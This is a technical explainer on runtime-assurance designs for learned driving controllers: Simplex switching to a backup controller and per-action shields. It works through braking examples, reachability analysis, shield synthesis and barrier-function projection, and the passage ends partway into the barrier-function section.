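# Simplex switching and per-action shielding for learned driving controllers

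## The problem both designs address

A learned driving controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers, accelerates and brakes a car using patterns it learned from recorded driving or from trial and error, rather than rules an engineer wrote. Nobody can yet prove that such a program always drives safely, so engineers put a safeguard between it and the car. Two well-known safeguards differ in how much control they take from the learned controller. A Simplex architecture has a monitor and a simpler backup controller that engineers can argue is safe. When the monitor triggers, the backup controller takes full control of the car. A shield checks every action the learned controller proposes and blocks, replaces or slightly changes only the unsafe ones.

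Some learned driving controllers output a steering angle and an acceleration directly. Others output a trajectory, a list of positions and speeds for the next few seconds, which a conventional tracking controller turns into wheel and pedal movements. Others only choose a manoeuvre, such as a lane change. Steering and acceleration commands typically change ten or more times a second, while manoeuvres change far less often. At ten commands a second, a controller issues 36,000 commands in an hour of driving, each computed from camera images and other sensor readings that will never recur exactly.

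Testing cannot cover all the situations a learned driving controller may face. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability*, Musau, Hamilton and colleagues (2022) call it infeasible for autonomous vehicles because a convincing demonstration of reliability would take a prohibitive number of tests. For a sense of scale, commercial aviation considers a failure "extremely improbable" if it occurs about once in a billion flight hours. A single car would need some 114,000 years of non-stop driving to collect a billion hours, and a fleet of 10,000 cars would need more than eleven years. If the manufacturer then retrained the network, the test results would apply only to the old version.

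There are two obstacles to proving that a learned driving controller is safe. Musau and colleagues found that, as of 2022, most methods for formally analyzing neural networks had not scaled to deployed models with millions or billions of parameters. Better tools may raise that limit, but designers would still be unable to list in advance every condition the car will meet. A proof about a network requires a specification of which inputs can occur and which outputs are acceptable for each, and no complete specification exists for street scenes recorded by a camera.

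*The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini et al., 2025) lists several causes of failure: objects that were absent from the training data, adversarial attacks (small malicious changes to the input, including printed patches placed in the street, that produce a confident wrong output) and irregular timing. Irregular timing is unrelated to what the network learned. It arises because graphics processors and deep-learning software are designed for a short average response time, not a short worst case, so a correct output can still arrive late. At 20 m/s, a vehicle travels two metres during a delay of a tenth of a second.

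### Separating safety from performance

Runtime assurance is any mechanism that watches a running controller and overrides it when needed to keep the system safe. The safety proof then covers this mechanism instead of the learned driver. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a primary controller that pursues performance and a separate mechanism that enforces safety. The mechanism takes in the system's current state and the primary controller's desired command, and outputs the command that reaches the machine. This command must keep the system within its safety constraints and should stay as close to the desired command as those constraints allow.

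The mechanism does not depend on how the primary controller works inside, so a larger network does not make the safety proof harder, and retraining does not force engineers to repeat it. Hobbs and colleagues acknowledge that runtime assurance adds components that can fail, requires more testing and enlarges the surface for cyber-attacks. They advise against it where a simple controller would do the whole job, and they do not present it as a substitute for some confidence in the primary controller.

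The second aim, staying close to the desired command, makes the design hard. Musau and colleagues note that leaving the backup controller in charge all the time would be perfectly safe. But the learned driver would then serve no purpose. The researchers compare the two-controller arrangement to a driving instructor's car with two steering wheels and two sets of brakes, in which the student may drive as long as the instructor can still step in.

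Fighter aircraft already carry such a mechanism, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which is a Simplex design with the pilot as the unverified controller. The system projects the path of a recovery manoeuvre and compares it with the terrain ahead, plus a buffer. If the path meets the buffered terrain, the system takes over, flies one fixed manoeuvre, and returns control once the path is clear of the ground. In May 2016 a student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, his F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

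The designers of the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System ranked their requirements in this order: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. One pilot told researchers that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. To find out how late the system could intervene, a 1995 study had pilots fly at the ground from various angles and speeds and pull up when they reached their own limit of comfort. The designers decided to count an automatic recovery as free of nuisance if it begins less than 1.5 seconds before the point at which a pull-up would scrape the ground. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* page credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014. This record supports the principle more than it supports any particular design for cars, because terrain stands still and the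 aircraft carries a map of it, while much of what a car must avoid moves.

### Allowable states and safe states

Auto GCAS has to act before the aircraft crashes, so it cannot treat the aircraft as safe just because it has not crashed yet. The same is true for a car, and the difference between not having crashed and being safe can be defined precisely using two sets of states. A state is the list of numbers that describes the car and its surroundings at one instant, such as position, speed and the distance to whatever is ahead.

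The allowable set contains all states that break no safety rule at this moment. If the only rule is "do not hit the wall", every state with some gap between the car and the wall is allowable. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. This state is allowable, but the car will crash because its tyres and brakes have limited force. The rules therefore have to account for whether the car can still stop in time.

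The property that looks ahead is forward invariance. A set S of states is forward invariant if a car that is in S at some time t₀ stays in S at every later time:

x(t₀) ∈ S ⇒ x(t) ∈ S for all t ≥ t₀

Here x(t) is the state at time t. If S is also inside the allowable set, a car that starts in S never breaks a rule. Forward invariance depends on both the car and its controller. The same set of states can be invariant under hard braking but not under coasting, so there are many such sets, one or more for each controller. The largest contains every state from which at least one available control can keep the car allowable forever. Control theorists call this largest set the viability kernel, and "safe set" without qualification will mean the same thing here. From an allowable state outside it, the car will eventually break a rule whatever it does.

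The literature on shields reaches the same idea in a different way. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading for a cliff, which must slow down long before the edge, and so long before any sensor could register a fall. The paper treats the problem as a game between the controller and its environment, in which the controller must never enter a state from which the environment can force a violation. This makes the idea usefully stricter, because a state is safe only if the controller can cope with every move that the model allows the environment.

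### A car, an obstacle and a brake

A small example shows where the two designs differ. A car travels in a straight line at speed v towards a stationary obstacle a distance d away. Its brakes can decelerate it at up to b = 6 m/s², and its controller issues a new command every 0.1 s. The example ignores steering.

Under full braking the car needs v/b seconds to stop, and its average speed over that time is v/2, so it covers v²/(2b) metres. It can stop in time exactly when

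d ≥ v²/(2b)

and this inequality defines the safe set. At 20 m/s (72 km/h) the car needs 3.3 seconds and 33.3 m. Because speed enters squared, the distance is only 8.3 m at 10 m/s but 75 m at 30 m/s. Hobbs and colleagues work through the same case with b set to 1.

A car travelling at 20 m/s, 30 m from an obstacle, is still in the allowable set. Even if it brakes as hard as it can now, it will hit the obstacle at 6.3 m/s, about 23 km/h. Braking is still worthwhile because it removes most of the energy from the crash, but the crash became unavoidable 3.3 m earlier.

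The safety margin, d − v²/(2b), measures how far the car is from the edge of the safe set. In this example, it is the gap that would remain after an emergency stop. Under full braking, the margin stays constant because the gap and the stopping distance shrink at the same rate. At constant speed, it falls by v metres every second, which at 20 m/s is 2 m per control step. If the car accelerates at 2 m/s², the margin falls faster, by about 2.7 m per step, because the stopping distance grows while the gap shrinks.

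Those two metres matter because the controller acts only once per step. With a gap of 35 m at 20 m/s, the car is inside the safe set with 1.7 m to spare. After one more step at constant speed, the gap is 33 m, but the car needs 33.3 m and can no longer stop in time. Any safeguard must therefore override the command while the car is still safe. Foo makes the same point in slides on *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a 2001 paper by the computer scientist Lui Sha. The limit of what is allowed cannot be the switching rule, just as nobody prevents a collision by stopping a car right before the wall. The monitor determines how far ahead of that limit to act and how to calculate that margin.

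The 33.3 m figure depends on the car being able to brake at 6 m/s². On a wet road that halves the available braking, the car needs 66.7 m, and a safeguard that still assumes 6 m/s² would wrongly classify a car at 40 m as safe. Hobbs and colleagues warn more generally that guarantees derived from a model are invalid where the real system deviates significantly from it. The required distance also depends on the backup controller. One that never brakes harder than 4 m/s², for passenger comfort, needs at least 50 m to stop the car. Between 33.3 m and 50 m, braking at 6 m/s² would still stop the car in time, but handing over to that controller would end in a collision.

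### Two origins

Simplex began as a way to replace running software in factories and defence systems. Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi (1995), in *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems*, describe a plant that never adopted a proven improvement to its process because the last change to the control code had stopped production and the line manager did not want that to happen again. The usual protection, running several copies of a program that vote on each output, did not help. If engineers upgraded a minority of the copies, the majority outvoted the improvement, and if they upgraded the majority, a bug in the new version made the system fail. Sha and colleagues proposed using controllers that differ in their outputs but satisfy the same requirements, with a trusted one ready to take over if a new one misbehaved. In their demonstration, a computer balanced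 an inverted pendulum while audience members rewrote the control software and inserted bugs. These changes could improve the control but not make it worse.

Sha's 2001 paper turned this into a general principle, "using simplicity to control complexity". Sha later explained it in *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* with the example of sorting. Suppose engineers can verify a slow sorting program but not a fast one. They run the fast one, allow it only to rearrange the list, check that the result is in order, and use the slow one if the check fails or time runs out. The output is always correct and usually quick.

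In driving, there is often no way to check whether a steering command is correct. Sha instead allows a command if the simple controller can still recover from the state it leads to. His practical example is the Boeing 777, whose sophisticated normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range that a secondary controller, based on the older control laws of the 747, can handle. A neural network can serve as the complex component without any change to the scheme, although Sha and his colleagues first had ordinary software upgrades in mind.

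Shielding comes from formal methods, the branch of computer science that proves properties of programs. Bloem and others had proposed attaching a shield to a system at run time, and a paper by Alshiekh and colleagues, published by the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence in 2018, adapted the idea to reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a program learns by trying actions and collecting rewards, so it may take dangerous actions before it learns to avoid them. Alshiekh and colleagues therefore wrote the safety rules in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must hold over time, and computed the shield from those rules and a coarse model of the environment before any learning began. The shield works both during and after training, and it forbids an action only if that action could endanger safety.

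Because of these histories, the two designs differ in how much control the learned driver loses after one unsafe command. An engineer replacing a faulty upgrade has reason to distrust the whole program once it misbehaves, whereas a learner that picks one bad action may pick a good one at the next step, and it needs the practice. If the car is again travelling at 20 m/s with 35 m of road left, and the learned driver's next command is to hold that speed, both designs must override the command. A Simplex switch hands the car to the backup controller, which drives until some rule returns control. A shield substitutes a safe command for this one step, then checks the learned driver's next command a tenth of a second later.

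## How a Simplex switch decides

A Simplex switch adds a backup controller, a monitor and decision logic to the learned driver. The backup controller computes a command in every cycle, even while the learned driver is controlling the car, so a safe command is always ready. The monitor tests whether the learned driver's command is acceptable. The decision logic then sends one of the two commands to the car unaltered.

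In the braking example, the backup controller is as simple as possible: its command is always −6 m/s². One cycle lasts 0.1 s and runs as follows:

1. The sensors measure the car's speed and the gap to the obstacle.
2. The learned driver proposes an acceleration, and the backup controller computes its own.
3. The monitor predicts the speed and the gap at the end of the cycle if the car carries out the learned driver's command.
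4. The monitor tests whether the backup controller could still stop the car in time from that predicted state.
5. If it could, the decision logic passes on the learned driver's command. If not, it passes on the backup controller's command.
6. The car carries out the chosen command for 0.1 s, and the next cycle begins.

The switch tests the predicted state because the backup controller's next chance to act is at the end of the cycle. This switch makes a new decision each cycle, while others keep the backup controller in charge until a separate release condition is met.

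There are two standard ways to carry out the test in step 4. Hobbs and colleagues call them explicit and implicit.

### The explicit monitor

For an explicit monitor, engineers work out a set S of safe states before the car drives and store it in a form that a computer can test quickly. S must lie inside the allowable set. It must also be forward invariant under the backup controller, so that the car stays in S for as long as the backup controller drives. Let x be the current state, u_L the learned driver's command, u_B the backup controller's command, and F(x, u) the state that a model of the car predicts one cycle after command u. The algorithm is then:

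1. Compute the candidate next state x′ = F(x, u_L).
2. If x′ is in S, output u_L.
3. Otherwise, output u_B.

*A Universal Framework for Generalized Run Time Assurance with JAX Automatic Differentiation* (Ravaioli, Dunlap and Hobbs, 2022) presents reusable software that implements this rule. An engineer supplies the safety constraints, a model of the motion and a backup controller, and the software builds the switch from them.

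In the braking example, S contains every state with d ≥ v²/12. Suppose the car is travelling at 20 m/s when the learned driver requests +1 m/s². By the end of the cycle, the car would be travelling at 20.1 m/s and would have covered 20 × 0.1 + ½ × 1 × 0.1² = 2.005 m. Stopping from 20.1 m/s takes another 20.1²/12 = 33.67 m. The monitor therefore accepts the request only if the current gap is at least the sum of these distances, about 35.7 m. If the gap is smaller, the switch commands −6 m/s².

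The threshold depends on the command as well as the state. With a gap of 35.5 m, the monitor rejects +1 m/s² but would accept a request to hold 20 m/s, which needs only 35.3 m. The switch can only pass the request through or brake fully, so it brakes fully when the gap is a few centimetres too short for the request, even if holding the speed for one more cycle would have been safe.

With the gentler backup controller, which never brakes harder than 4 m/s², the same request needs a gap of 52.5 m, so the switch replaces the learned driver almost 17 m earlier, however well it drives.

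### The implicit monitor

When a system has many state variables, engineers may be unable to work out S in advance. An implicit monitor needs only a small region B, called the backup set, in which safety is easy to establish. For a car facing a stationary obstacle, B can be the set of states in which the car stands still with some gap left. The monitor then finds out by simulation whether the backup controller can get there:

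1. Compute the candidate next state x′ = F(x, u_L).
2. Simulate the backup controller from x′ for N cycles.
3. If every simulated state is allowable and the last one is in B, output u_L.
4. Otherwise, output u_B.

From 20.1 m/s the simulated car needs 3.35 s to stop, so N must be at least 34. With a long enough simulation, the implicit monitor gives the same 35.7 m threshold without an explicit formula for S. If N were 20, the simulated car could stop from at most 12 m/s. The monitor would reject every command that led to a higher speed, even on an empty road, because the simulation would end with the car still moving.

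Hobbs and colleagues ran both monitors on a model of a car heading for a wall, with ten updates a second and a primary controller that demanded full acceleration throughout. The two monitors behaved almost identically. An explicit monitor requires engineers to prepare a large invariant set, while an implicit one requires a backup controller, a small backup set and enough computing power to run the simulation in every cycle. The monitor in Auto GCAS is implicit.

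An implicit monitor also adapts more easily. If the road turns wet, the software can lower the braking figure in the simulation, whereas an explicit monitor needs a new set. But small errors in the measured state or the model can grow over a long simulated manoeuvre, so the later part of the prediction is less reliable.

### Why the car stays safe, and under what assumptions

The safety argument is a proof by induction over control cycles. Suppose the car is in S at the start of a cycle. If the monitor accepts the learned driver's command, the next state is in S, because the monitor checked this before accepting it. If the monitor rejects the command, the backup controller acts, and the next state is in S because S is forward invariant under the backup controller. A car that starts in S therefore stays in S, whatever the learned driver proposes.

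For the implicit monitor, S is the set of all states from which the simulation succeeds. The backup controller keeps the car in this set. If a simulation of N cycles ends in B, then after the backup controller has driven for one cycle, the remaining N − 1 cycles still lead to B. A new simulation of N cycles adds one cycle at the end, which starts in B. Since B is forward invariant under the backup controller, the new simulation also ends in B.

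The proof holds only under certain assumptions:

- The car starts in S.
- The sensors report the true state, which is a separate burden of proof.
- The model predicts the next state correctly, including the grip of the tyres and the movements of anything the car could hit.
- The backup controller really does keep the car in S, or in B for the implicit monitor.
- The monitor finishes its test before the cycle ends.
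- Nothing goes wrong between the instants that the monitor checks.

The last assumption is harmless in the braking example because the gap only shrinks, so it is smallest at the final instant. But a swerving car could clip a kerb between two simulated positions that are both clear of it. Hobbs and colleagues suggest simulating in finer steps or shrinking the allowable set by a calculated amount.

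Engineers can leave a buffer for model errors by having the monitor test against a smaller set inside S. Hobbs and colleagues add that the backup controller should ideally bring the car back to the smaller set if a disturbance pushes it out. If the buffer in the braking example is a fixed two metres, a car that loses one of those metres on a slippery patch never regains it, because full braking keeps the safety margin constant. A better way to create the buffer is to calculate stopping distances for 5 m/s² when the brakes deliver 6 m/s². The calculated margin then grows during braking, by 4 m per second at 20 m/s. However, the threshold for the +1 m/s² request also rises, from 35.7 m to 42.4 m.

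If engineers can quantify the uncertainty, the monitor can predict a set of possible futures, called a reach tube, instead of a single one. For example, if the brakes might slow the car at anywhere from 5 to 7 m/s², the tube contains the car's position for every value in that range. The monitor accepts a command only if the whole tube stays clear of the obstacle. The induction argument still holds as long as the real car stays within the assumed range.

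The safety of a Simplex switch depends heavily on how well its model matches the real vehicle. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which a delivery robot had to stay within one metre of a path while the steering commands of its main controller were deliberately reversed. The monitor looked one control cycle ahead, as the proof requires. In 4,000 simulated runs that used the same equations as the proof, the robot never strayed more than 0.98 m. The physical robot, with the same one-cycle prediction, strayed between 5.4 and 11.4 m. The proof was correct, but its equations left out effects such as wheel slip and the delay before the motors respond.

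Jäger and colleagues restored safety by having the monitor assume that the main controller's command would persist for 15 cycles, or 0.75 s. The robot then stayed within 0.69 m of the path on all the circular test tracks. In the braking example, looking 0.75 s ahead would raise the threshold from 35.7 m to 51.2 m. Jäger and colleagues chose the number of cycles by trial, first in a more realistic simulator and then on the robot, so the evidence for safety is now a successful test rather than a proof. They propose to include slip and motor delay in the proof in future work.

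### Where the safe set comes from

The braking example has a formula for S because the car moves along a line and its backup controller does only one thing. For more realistic systems, engineers have to approximate S. The approximation must never include an unsafe state, so it leaves out some safe ones. In each of those states, the switch takes control away from the learned driver unnecessarily. A better approximation usually takes more computing time, either before the drive or during it.

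The cheapest method at run time uses a Lyapunov function. Such a function gives each state a number, comparable to its energy, that falls while the backup controller is driving. Since the number cannot rise, the car can never leave the set of states below a chosen value. Hobbs and colleagues give an example that can be read as simplified lane keeping, with x₁ as the offset from the lane centre and x₂ as the sideways speed. Both must stay between −1 and 1, and the backup controller commands a sideways acceleration of −x₁ − x₂. A Lyapunov function for this system is

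V = 1.2x₁² + 0.2x₁x₂ + 1.1x₂²

Under the backup controller, V falls at a rate of 0.2x₁² + 2x₂², which is positive everywhere except at the centre. The states with V ≤ 1 form an ellipse that fits inside the allowable square, so it is a valid S. The monitor only has to evaluate three terms and compare their sum with 1.

The ellipse covers about 69% of the square, and some of the states outside it are also safe. The method can miss safe states in general, because the real safe region may be lopsided or have dents that an ellipse cannot follow. A good Lyapunov function is also hard to find for a complicated system. If the equations of motion and the safety limits are linear, a standard optimisation produces both the backup controller and the switching rule. No comparably direct method exists for nonlinear systems, which include any car that steers.

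Reachability analysis calculates all the states that the system can reach from a starting region under the backup controller, without a search for a suitable function. Software does this for whole sets of states at a time, usually simple shapes such as boxes, until each new box lies entirely inside those already calculated. The backup controller can then no longer take the system anywhere new, so the collection of boxes is forward invariant. If no box contains an unsafe state, the collection can serve as S.

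In *Provable Correct and Adaptive Simplex Architecture for Bounded-Liveness Properties*, Maderbacher, Schupp and colleagues applied this method to a simulated racing car whose backup controller steers towards the middle of the track and stops. The car had to stay on the track and, if it drove onto the kerb, get off it within two time units. Because of this time limit, the state has to include a timer as well as the car's position, heading and speed. Calculating the first safe set took about 20 minutes on a desktop computer, and each switching test during the drive took about 10 milliseconds.

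Reachability analysis overestimates the set of reachable states because a simple shape rarely fits that set exactly. The software encloses the set in a slightly larger box, then encloses everything reachable from that box, and so on. The excess accumulates, which is called the wrapping effect, until the software can no longer prove that some safe states are safe.

Maderbacher and colleagues reduce this loss with what they call proofs on demand. When the main controller is about to enter a state outside the known safe set, the software tries to prove that the backup controller could recover from there. If it succeeds, it adds that state and its neighbours to S permanently. One proof took less than a second. That is still too slow for a 0.1 s cycle, so a car on the road would have to use the backup controller in the meantime and benefit from the proof on a later visit. On the simulated track,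 most of the proofs came in the first lap, and later laps needed about 40 each. When the researchers made the neighbourhood covered by each proof four times as wide, the number of extensions to S fell from 2,945 to 803, but the backup controller stepped in 268 times instead of 123, because proofs about larger regions fail more often.

Jäger and colleagues did almost all of the computation before the drive. They first used a method related to Lyapunov functions to find a small ellipse around the path in which the backup controller is certain to converge. They then divided the surrounding states into boxes and used reachability analysis to prove, for each box, that the robot would enter the ellipse without straying more than a metre. They did this separately for different ranges of path curvature. During the drive, the monitor uses only the results for the curvatures just ahead, so a sharp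 bend elsewhere on the route does not shrink the safe set on a straight stretch. The advance computation took about 100 minutes for one backup controller. Each decision during the drive took 0.028 milliseconds on average and 4.13 milliseconds at worst, out of a 50-millisecond cycle. But the robot's state has only two variables, and the number of boxes would rise steeply with each one added.

Reachability analysis can instead be done while the vehicle is moving. It then has to cover only the present state and the next few seconds, so less overestimation accumulates. In *Real-time reachability for verified simplex design*, Bak, Johnson and colleagues (2015) combined a set calculated in advance with reachability analysis at run time and proved that the combination is safe. On an inverted pendulum, the usable region was 227% larger than with the earlier approach. The 2016 journal version, which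 has the same title, gives the gain as "over twice as large" and reports that the calculation also ran on small embedded processors. Musau and colleagues later used run-time reachability analysis as the switching test for model cars among moving opponents.

Online analysis has to meet a deadline in every cycle. *WCET-aware reachability for verified simplex design* presents an algorithm that adjusts its precision to the time available and has a guaranteed upper limit on its running time. On one microcontroller, the lowest limit was 32.9 milliseconds, at the lowest precision, which would take up about a third of the braking example's 0.1 s cycle.

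### Black-Box Simplex

All these methods assume that engineers can prove something about the backup controller. This is easy if the controller only brakes in a straight line. A backup controller that has to steer through traffic to the side of the road is a complicated program, perhaps a neural network. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) removed the need to verify the backup controller. In every cycle, the backup controller proposes a complete plan, and a verified decision module checks the plan before relying on it.

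A plan is a sequence of commands that begins with the learned driver's command and continues with the backup controller's. It counts as permanently safe if the car stays in allowable states while it carries out the whole sequence and then repeats the last command for ever. This must hold for every disturbance that the model permits. For a car, Mehmood and colleagues suggest a plan that steers to the side of the road and stops. The decision module always has one permanently safe plan in store, and each cycle has these steps:

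1. The learned driver proposes a command.
2. The backup controller builds a new plan that starts with this command.
3. The decision module checks the new plan. If the plan is permanently safe, it replaces the stored one. Otherwise the old plan stays in place.
4. The car carries out the first command of the stored plan, and the module deletes that command from the plan.

Suppose the car in the braking example is doing 20 m/s with a gap of 40 m, and the learned driver requests +1 m/s² in every cycle. The first plan is to accelerate for one cycle and then brake at 6 m/s² until the car stops. This requires 35.7 m, so the module stores the plan and the car accelerates. In the second cycle the gap is 38.0 m and a new plan of the same kind requires 36.0 m, so the module accepts it too. In the third cycle the car is doing 20.2 m/s, the gap is just under 36.0 m and the new plan would require 36.4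 m. The module rejects it and continues with the plan from the second cycle, whose next command is to brake. If the car followed this plan to the end, it would stop about two metres short of the obstacle.

The module also carries out the next command of the stored plan if the backup controller crashes, outputs nonsense or takes too long, or if the check itself runs out of time. It can accept a new plan in the next cycle, which puts the learned driver back in control. If no acceptable plan arrives, the car completes the stored plan and remains parked.

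Mehmood and colleagues proved two theorems about this design. The first is that if the car starts with a permanently safe plan and the decision module accepts only permanently safe plans, the car stays safe whatever the learned driver and the backup controller do. The proof is again by induction, with the stored plan in place of the set S. After the car carries out one command of a permanently safe plan, the rest of the plan is still permanently safe, and the module replaces it only with another permanently safe plan.

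The first theorem covers only safety, so a module that rejected every new plan would also satisfy it. Under the second theorem, which covers what the researchers call transparency, the learned driver's command always reaches the car if three conditions hold: every command it proposes leaves some safe plan available, the backup controller always finds such a plan when one exists, and the decision module accepts every plan that is permanently safe. Real components will not fully meet these conditions, but a poor backup controller reduces performance rather than safety. For example, if it always planned gentle braking at 3 m/s², the module would reject the +1 m/s² request at any gap below about 69 m, although a harder stop would have been possible.

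The researchers tested the design in simulations of robots and aircraft. In one simulation, neural networks derived from a collision avoidance system for two aircraft had to keep three F-16s at least 1,500 feet apart. On their own, the networks let two of the aircraft come within 175 feet of each other. When the same networks served as the backup controller in Black-Box Simplex, the smallest separation was 1,602 feet. With four aircraft, the networks were safe on their own but kept the aircraft at least 5,342 feet apart. Black-Box Simplex let them pass 1,600 feet apart, which disturbed their intended routes much less.

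Safety now depends on proving that the decision module and its model of the world are correct. Jäger and colleagues object that checking whole plans at run time risks missing deadlines on the modest computers that vehicles carry. The stored plan prevents a missed deadline from causing a crash, but a car that often missed deadlines would keep braking for no visible reason. The plan is also a fixed list of commands that does not respond to what happens along the way. In the robot simulations, a small uncertainty about the starting speed made the range of possible positions widen with every step, because the plan did not correct for it.

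The hardest condition to meet in driving is that a stored plan must remain safe under every disturbance in the model. If a pedestrian steps into the road after the module has checked the plan, the guarantee holds only if the model allowed for that pedestrian. Allowing for a pedestrian behind every parked car would force the learned driver to go very slowly, but the proof would not apply to real streets if the model ignored these pedestrians.

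## How a shield corrects an action

In the braking example, when the car is travelling at 20 m/s with a gap of 35.5 m and the learned controller requests +1 m/s², the Simplex switch applies full braking. But any acceleration from −6 to about +0.49 m/s² would be safe in that state, and a shield can apply any of them. At +0.49 m/s², the car ends the cycle at 20.05 m/s with 33.5 m left, exactly the distance it needs to stop.

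### Masking, replacement and projection

*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) sorts shields by what they do with an unsafe action. Let A(x) be the set of actions that a verifier has proved safe in state x. The verifier may reject a safe action, but it must never accept an unsafe one.

Action masking removes unsafe actions before the learned controller chooses one. Alshiekh and colleagues call this a preemptive shield. Suppose a network gives a 60% probability to changing lane, 30% to staying in lane and 10% to braking, and the lane change is unsafe. The mask removes the lane change and rescales the other two probabilities, so the network stays in lane with 75% probability and brakes with 25%. The verifier has to check every available action in every state, and engineers need access to the step in which the network chooses an action.

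Masking is better suited to a list of manoeuvres than to accelerations, because accelerations form a continuous range. Krasowski and colleagues proposed squeezing the learned driver's entire output range into a safe range, with a formula that requires both ranges to have the same midpoint. In the braking example, if the car can accelerate at anything from −6 to +2 m/s², the midpoint is −2, and the widest safe range around it runs from −4.49 to +0.49. A request for +1 m/s² becomes −0.13, but a request for full braking becomes −4.49, so the mask weakens a command that was already safe. At the edge of the safe set, where only full braking is safe, no safe range has that midpoint. Krasowski and colleagues acknowledge that the formula can be too restrictive and suggest more flexible shapes.

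Action replacement lets the learned driver choose first and overwrites the choice if it is unsafe:

u = u_L if u_L is in A(x), and u = ψ(x) otherwise

Here u_L is the learned driver's command and ψ is a rule for picking a safe substitute. The rule can draw a safe action at random, which helps a learner explore but on the road could mean anything from slight acceleration to full braking. It can also call a failsafe controller. Krasowski and colleagues consider this the only feasible option when a situation is too complex to compute A(x) in time, since the verifier then has to check only one proposal. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the learned driver output a ranked list of actions, from which the shield takes the first safe one.

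Action projection picks the safe action closest to the one the learned driver wanted:

u = the action in A(x) with the smallest distance to u_L

In the example, projection turns +1 m/s² into +0.49 m/s². Projection needs a meaningful distance between actions. Accelerations have one, but maneuvers such as braking, staying in lane and changing lanes do not. Of the 18 driving studies listed in the survey by Krasowski and colleagues, seven use action replacement, five use projection and six use masking.

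### Computing a shield from a rule

Each kind of shield needs A(x). For a finite list of actions, Alshiekh and colleagues compute it from a rule in temporal logic. In this notation, G means "always" and X means "at the next step", so G(gap > 0) states that the car never hits the obstacle. Rules can also span several steps. The paper's main example is a water tank whose valve must stay shut for three seconds after closing, which includes the formula

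G((open ∧ X close) → (XX close ∧ XXX close))

The computation then has five steps:

1. Translate the rule into an automaton, a finite machine that reads events one at a time and enters an error state as soon as they break the rule.
2. Write a second automaton that contains every behaviour of the environment that engineers consider possible.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment chooses what happens and the controller chooses an action. The controller loses if the game reaches the error state.
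4. Find the winning region W, the set of states from which the controller can avoid losing for ever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each state, allow exactly those actions that lead to W for every possible move of the environment.

A coarse version of the braking car is small enough to solve by hand. It divides the road into cells and time into steps, and the car can travel at up to three cells per step. Braking lowers the speed by one. The environment determines whether the lower speed applies before or after the car moves, so a car that brakes from speed 2 advances either one or two cells. A gap of zero is a collision.

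*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Koenighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method for step 4, which works backwards from the collision. The first round collects the states from which the environment can force a collision in the next step, even if the car brakes. Each later round adds the states from which the environment can force the car into a state already collected. The method stops when a round adds no new states.

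| Speed | Gaps added in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Smallest safe gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | none | 2 |
| 2 | 1, 2 | 3 | none | 4 |
| 3 | 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5 | 6 | 7 |

Now suppose the car is at speed 2 with a gap of 5. If it holds its speed, the gap becomes 3, which is outside W, so the shield forbids holding. If it brakes, it will be at speed 1 with a gap of 3 or 4, and both are safe. With a gap of 6, the shield would allow it to hold.

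The water tank leads to a game with 602 states. The tank holds 100 litres, up to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open, and an open valve must stay open for three seconds. Six more litres could therefore arrive before the valve may close again, so the finished shield forbids opening it above a level of 93, a limit that no one wrote into the rule. The shield also has to track how long ago the valve moved, so it is a state machine rather than a table of forbidden actions.

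Alshiekh and colleagues proved that such a shield interferes as little as possible, forbidding an action only if some environment that fits the model and everything observed so far could turn that action into a violation. This minimum depends on the model, because a coarser model admits more environments and so makes the shield forbid more actions. If the real environment does something that the model excludes, the controller wins the game by definition, and the shield guarantees nothing from then on. Koenighofer and colleagues therefore advise engineers to define a fallback, such as braking, for states outside W.

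In traffic, a shield that treats every other road user as an opponent may leave the car no safe action. Koenighofer and colleagues also describe probabilistic shields, which allow an action if, after taking it, the car could still keep its probability of reaching an unsafe state within a fixed number of steps below a threshold. The threshold applies separately at each step, so if a learned driver takes the permitted risk every time, its probability of reaching an unsafe state over the whole drive can exceed the threshold.

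### Barrier functions and the nearest safe command

Steering angles and accelerations vary continuously, so engineers usually compute the projection from a barrier function instead of a game. A barrier function h(x) is positive inside the safe set, zero at its edge and negative outside. In the braking example, the safety margin serves as the barrier function: h = d − v²/12. If the car accelerates at a, the margin changes at the rate

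ḣ = −v(1 + a/6)

The car stays in the safe set if the margin never falls below zero. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, compare several conditions that guarantee this. Older work required ḣ ≥ 0 everywhere, which is far too strict: in the example, it would force the car to brake fully whenever it moves, even a kilometre from the obstacle. Other researchers imposed ḣ ≥ 0 only at the edge of the safe set. The command can then jump when the car reaches the edge, and it may begin to chatter. Ames and colleagues instead require

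ḣ ≥ −α(h)

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. Far from the edge, the margin may shrink quickly. As the margin approaches zero, so does the rate at which it may shrink.

The shield solves the following problem in every cycle:

minimise ‖u − u_L‖² subject to ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)) and u within the limits of the actuators

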